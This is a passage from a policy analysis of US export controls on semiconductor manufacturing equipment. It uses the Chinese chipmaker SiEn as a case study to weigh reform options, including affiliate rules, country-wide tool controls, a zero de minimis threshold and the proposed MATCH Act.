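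Servicing is an important part of this gap. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on the controls, testified to Congress that allied companies still had staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including Huawei's. McGuire (2025) argued in *Protecting the Foundation* that China probably could not keep its lithography machines running without ASML's help. Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* that the Trump administration raised the issue with both governments in early 2025.

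ASML's unapproved US licence applications for SiEn don't show that SiEn had lost ASML's support, because ASML could have supplied much of what SiEn needed from the Netherlands without American approval. Some of the applications also named ASML's own repair subsidiaries in China as recipients.

Sales data from after the listing are sparse, and none of the published figures isolate SiEn:

- ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted Chinese firms fell slightly in the first months of 2025, though they stayed above their 2022 level. The committee couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change, a brief adjustment or a matter of customers buying later in the year.
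- Lam's China revenue fell 10% year on year in the last three months of 2024, and its share of Lam's total dropped from 40% to 31%, according to Fortune (2025). But SiEn was on the list for only the last four weeks of that period.
- Applied Materials, Lam and KLA booked a combined $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025. Direct shipments of tools from the US to China fell by 34%, with factories in Singapore and Malaysia making up the difference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. US toolmakers clearly still had plenty of Chinese customers, whatever happened to their sales to SiEn.

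The most important effect of the delay may be the equipment SiEn was able to install before it was listed. Officials and analysts told the Washington Post that the long negotiations had let Chinese firms stockpile tools before the rules took effect. According to Nikkei, SiEn was building two more plants and starting 14 nm tests during much of the same period. No inventory of those plants is public, so it's unclear how much they depend on American machines bought after August 2023.

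An earlier listing might not have kept the same tools from Huawei. The committee's leaders believed that Huawei had turned to other firms after BIS listed PXW, and it might have done so again. The tools SiEn did buy will need parts and maintenance, and the listing makes American support much harder to obtain. Those machines could therefore become less useful over time, especially where no Japanese, Dutch or Chinese supplier can keep them running.

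## What could replace listing firms one by one?

A licence requirement on chipmaking tools for the whole of China is the only one of the main proposals that would clearly have stopped American tool sales to SiEn in August 2023 without anyone first working out the company's relationship with Huawei. It is also one of the most costly. Most of the others depend on information about the buyer that exporters and officials may not have had.

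### Why a list falls behind

Chinese cities and companies can set up chipmakers faster than BIS can list them, and once a tool is in China, its owner can move it. Patel and colleagues gave examples of both problems in October 2024. At SMIC, an automated overhead track called a wafer bridge carries wafers between two buildings, so the two are in practice a single fab. BIS had listed the building that worked on advanced chips. The other building officially ran only older processes and could import tools useful for both older and advanced chips.

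Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up in Shenzhen, was building its plant across the street from PXW, which BIS had listed in 2022. Pengjin said its business was gallium nitride, a material used mostly in power electronics, but it could import nearly any Western tool, including ones critical for 7 nm logic.

Neither example proves that tools or wafers crossed to the restricted side. But a supplier would struggle to notice if they did, especially because a buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and later install the tools elsewhere. Patel and colleagues call listing fabs one at a time "whack-a-mole". They argue that the US should treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable and assume that it can't control how a tool is used after delivery.

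Another difficulty is that a plant can move from 28 nm towards 14 nm under the same name, using many of the same machines. SiEn was already five years old when the trade group named it, and it didn't need a restricted neighbour.

### Faster listings and letters to suppliers

BIS could have acted against SiEn in 2023 without any new powers. If it had moved as fast as it did with PXW, it would have listed SiEn in early November 2023, about 13 months sooner than it did. It could also have told individual suppliers by letter that sales to SiEn needed a licence.

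Hua Hong, the chipmaker that is licensing SMIC's technology, shows how quickly letters can work. Its plans for 7 nm production became public in March 2026, and by late April suppliers had reportedly halted tool shipments. But Hua Hong was an easier case because the reports about it concerned advanced-node production, which is what the end-use control covers. The warning about SiEn concerned a hidden customer, so a letter would probably have had to rely on the risk of diversion to Huawei, for which the public evidence was weak.

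Even a list that is updated quickly can miss new companies. Patel and colleagues want BIS to update it every month and to check the sites near restricted fabs, because they found several suspicious ones in satellite photos. Those checks would have flagged Pengjin but probably not SiEn, because no public report places a listed fab beside SiEn's site in Qingdao.

American letters and listings also leave foreign suppliers free to take the order. This matters less for tools that only American companies make well. And while the United States waits for allies to act, a firm can keep buying, as SiEn did before December 2024.

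### Counting affiliates automatically

In September 2025, BIS introduced a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. BIS would no longer have to find and name each subsidiary.

The rule would not have covered SiEn, because the city of Qingdao owned most of the company and no published shareholder record shows Huawei holding any stake. It would also have missed SwaySure and Pengxinxu, PXW's sister companies in Shenzhen, because it extends only to companies that a listed company owns.

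The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends applying restrictions automatically to "any affiliate" of a listed chipmaker. If "affiliate" included companies under common control, the rule would cover the Shenzhen firms but not SiEn, whose tie to Huawei seems to consist of engineers and technical help.

Ownership rules burden exporters, who must trace shareholders through several layers of Chinese companies, and a buyer can avoid the rules by selling just enough shares to fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would make evasion harder but require more tracing. Either way, the rule is most useful against subsidiaries that a listed company owns openly, and less useful against shadow fabs, which hide their ownership.

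The rule is not currently in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. BIS has yet to consider the public comments on the original rule, so exporters can't be sure that it will return in the same form.

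### Treating connected buildings as one fab

The wafer bridge suggests a narrower reform. If BIS treated connected buildings as a single facility, one advanced production line would bring the whole site under the end-use control.

This would not have affected SiEn in August 2023, because it had no known advanced line that its other buildings could be connected to. Once SiEn began testing 14 nm chips, which it had done by December 2024, suppliers would also have needed a licence to equip its 28 nm building if that building was connected to the 14 nm line.

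It's hard to say where such a rule should stop. A track that carries wafers between two buildings is good evidence that they work together, but a shared street is much weaker evidence because Chinese cities often group chip companies in the same industrial zone. A broad rule would therefore restrict plants that really do make older chips. Patel and colleagues doubt that controls on older chips achieve much, because China already has huge capacity and capable domestic tools for making them. They still accept that the US must restrict some older-chip plants if those plants may be helping advanced ones.

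### Assuming restricted use until the buyer proves otherwise

Under the current end-use control, an exporter can ship a tool without a licence if it reasonably concludes that the plant makes only older chips. Patel and colleagues would have the US presume a restricted use until proven otherwise. They also propose regular inspections, because a fab can easily change how it uses a tool after installation. The House Select Committee on the CCP would also require location tracking and notice to BIS of exports, and would bar sales to anyone except the final user.

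SiEn might well have passed the first check, because its known products in August 2023 suggest it could have shown an inspector a genuine mature-node fab. Location tracking might also have missed the 14 nm work if the tools stayed where SiEn had said they would be. A second or third inspection would have had the best chance of finding it.

But American officials can't enter a Chinese fab without permission, and a government that supports the plant has little reason to help them. The presumption partly solves this problem, because a buyer that refused an inspection would not get its tools. BIS would then have to be willing to refuse a large number of sales. The tools themselves could also provide information, since advanced machines send operating data to their makers' support staff. According to Patel and colleagues, however, Chinese national security law prohibits US companies from sharing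 this data with foreign parties.

What counts as advanced is also open to argument. CXMT's memory process fell under the October 2022 controls, but a new way of measuring its features in the 2023 rules put it just outside them. CXMT also relabelled the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. Patel and colleagues report that the underlying process did not change, so an inspector who visited the same production line before and after could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the controls covered it.

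### Controlling tools for the whole country

The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends country-wide controls on all tools that can process 300 mm wafers, the larger size used for most modern chips. The controls would also cover other tools that China can't easily replace, older immersion lithography machines, and the components and consumables that go with them.

This rule would have covered SiEn's 12-inch plant, which uses 300 mm wafers. From the day it took effect, SiEn would have needed a licence for each new American machine there, whoever its customers were. SiEn could have kept buying most tools for its 8-inch line, and machines already in place would have stayed there. But the rule would also have applied to almost every other Chinese chipmaker with a 12-inch plant. The committee defends that breadth partly by pointing out that state-owned enterprises provided 69% of the five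 toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, but state ownership is a poor indicator of whether a particular fab makes advanced chips.

#### The cost to toolmakers

The cost could be large because the toolmakers earn so much in China. In a 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Padilla and Representative Lofgren of California argued that some companies risked a "death spiral" and that restrictions were cutting into research spending.

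Patel and colleagues call this absurd. In the two years after October 2022, the American toolmakers had some of their best results ever, and research spending did not collapse. Executives at Applied Materials also sounded relaxed. The chief financial officer, Brice Hill, told investors in 2023 that the company would ship tools barred from China elsewhere. The chief executive, Gary Dickerson, later said the company had grown faster than the market even though trade rules had closed off more than 10% of its Chinese market.

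Those results are reassuring about the controls that existed at the time, but they are much weaker evidence about a ban on all 300 mm tools. The companies prospered partly because China kept buying, and Patel and colleagues themselves name Chinese sales as the main reason profit margins rose. Hill also assumes that other countries would build the factories that China could not.

The position has improved since then, at least for ASML. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, reported that ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Demand for AI chips had lifted its third-quarter sales to a record €11.7 billion. A company growing that fast could probably absorb the loss of a fifth of its sales.

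#### Foreign and Chinese substitutes

If the US acted alone, foreign companies could take some of the business. For example, only Lam and Tokyo Electron can make the cryogenic etching tools needed for advanced flash memory, so a ban on Lam alone would leave the Chinese market for those tools to Tokyo Electron. The House committee therefore wants allies to join, and would extend US controls to their tools if they refused.

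Chinese toolmakers are a harder problem, because American diplomacy can't get them to cooperate. Their share of the domestic market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and a ban would give Chinese fabs a stronger reason to buy from them. The committee argues that restrictions would change little, because Beijing already treats self-sufficiency as a top priority and has put an estimated $100 billion into its main chip investment fund. That seems too strong, since a fab that can still buy a better foreign machine has less reason to settle for a Chinese one, whatever the government wants.

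Patel and colleagues make a better argument, that selling foreign tools also helps Chinese competitors. Chinese fabs often install a domestic machine next to a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's results to calibrate the domestic one.

They also disagree with the committee about what to restrict. They would let Western companies keep competing in the market for tools that Chinese companies can already copy, such as those for older etching steps, and they want joint controls with allies on tools that are harder to copy. They would also restrict fewer than 100 critical components, including precision stages and the radio-frequency generators used in plasma tools. Component controls would make it harder for a Chinese supplier to replace the tools that SiEn could no longer import, though they would not have identified SiEn.

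This narrower version seems better than a blanket 300 mm rule because it gives up sales mainly of tools that China would have trouble replacing. SiEn could still have bought the tools that are easier to replace, but it could not have equipped a 14 nm line without the harder ones.

### A zero threshold for American content

A foreign-made tool normally falls under US export rules for China if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of it. Lowering the threshold to zero would bring almost every advanced Dutch and Japanese tool under those rules, since they all use some American components, software or technology.

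Widening the range of tools that US rules reach would not, on its own, have affected SiEn in August 2023, because SiEn was not yet a restricted buyer. It would have made a large difference after SiEn was listed in December 2024, because the listing left ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly free to keep selling to it. The Footnote 5 rule already gives the US much of the necessary legal reach, but BIS chose to exempt Japan and the Netherlands from it.

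Patel and colleagues think a zero threshold could leave China's existing advanced fabs badly impaired or inoperable within six months. They favour it even though they think it would seriously damage diplomatic relations, would likely provoke severe Chinese retaliation, and would give foreign companies a reason to design American parts out of their tools. They think companies could not remove those parts even in the medium term.

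A proposed zero threshold has already caused diplomatic friction with the Netherlands. U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would apply a zero threshold to tools from allies that don't match American controls. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill went "far, far too far", Quell reported. During a visit to Beijing, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, objected to unilateral decisions "that have extraterritorial effect", according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026).

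ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* recalls a discouraging precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European subsidiaries of American companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the sanctions within months. But the article points out that the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, whereas tool sales to China matter mainly to a few companies. The US has also been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments over chipmaking tools for years, so a new rule would hardly surprise them.

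### What the 2026 rule and the MATCH Act adopt

The latest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopts none of these proposals for chipmaking tools. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes one part that resembles the presumption of restricted use, but for chips rather than tools. When a chip designer that BIS has not approved orders certain advanced logic chips, the factory must presume that they are restricted data-centre chips, and the new rule leaves it fewer ways to show otherwise.

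The MATCH Act goes much further. The table compares the House bill, as its sponsors introduced it in April 2026, with the six proposals.

| Proposal | MATCH Act, as introduced |
|---|---|
| Faster listing | Agencies must identify restricted plants within 60 days, then once a year |
| Affiliates | Covers plants under common ownership or control with SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong or the flash-memory maker YMTC, with no percentage threshold |
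| Connected buildings | Covers every Chinese plant those companies own, whatever it makes, but has no general rule on neighbours |
| Presumed restricted use | No presumption about a plant's use of tools, and no inspections or tracking |
| Country-wide controls | All immersion lithography machines and several other types of tool, plus others that China can't match in quality and volume |
| Zero threshold | Applies to tools from allies that have not matched US controls after 150 days |

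The bill does not name SiEn, but its definition of a restricted plant could cover one like it. The definition includes any plant "manufacturing at the direction of" Huawei, and any plant whose owner has a technology transfer or collaboration agreement, or a similar arrangement, with Huawei. Plants owned by a city would not be exempt. If Nikkei Asia was right that Huawei's task force had been helping SiEn since about the end of 2022, SiEn would probably have met this definition in August 2023. Officials would still have had to find out about the arrangement, and with a yearly review they might not have done so any sooner than BIS did.

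The country-wide part of the bill doesn't have that problem. Chipmakers normally use immersion lithography at 28 nm, so SiEn would have needed a licence for any new immersion machine, under a policy of denying such licences. The bill also comes close to the division Patel and colleagues recommend, since it generally leaves out tools that China already makes in large numbers and to a comparable standard.

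Supporters expect limits on servicing to have the largest effect, because these reach machines that Chinese fabs have already installed. ChinaTalk is more doubtful than Chris McGuire, the former US official, about how much Chinese fabs depend on ASML's help. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are local hires who could keep doing the work for another employer, and unauthorised suppliers already sell many spare parts. China would have the most trouble with lithography, because it has no adequate machine of its own. A servicing ban would therefore probably slow plants like SiEn's and raise their costs well before it stopped them.

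Negotiators have since softened that provision. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of facing an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on how freely the administration grants permission. BIS's approvals for SMIC showed that a licence requirement can leave a lot of trade in place.

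The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*). In July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill along with two bills on AI chips (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add them to the defence bill.

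If the bill passes with its original timetable, agencies would have 150 days to issue the new controls and could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. That would give Chinese fabs up to eight months to stock up on tools, a risk noted in the bill. The version introduced would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk expects the law to be close to permanent because no president could reverse it alone.
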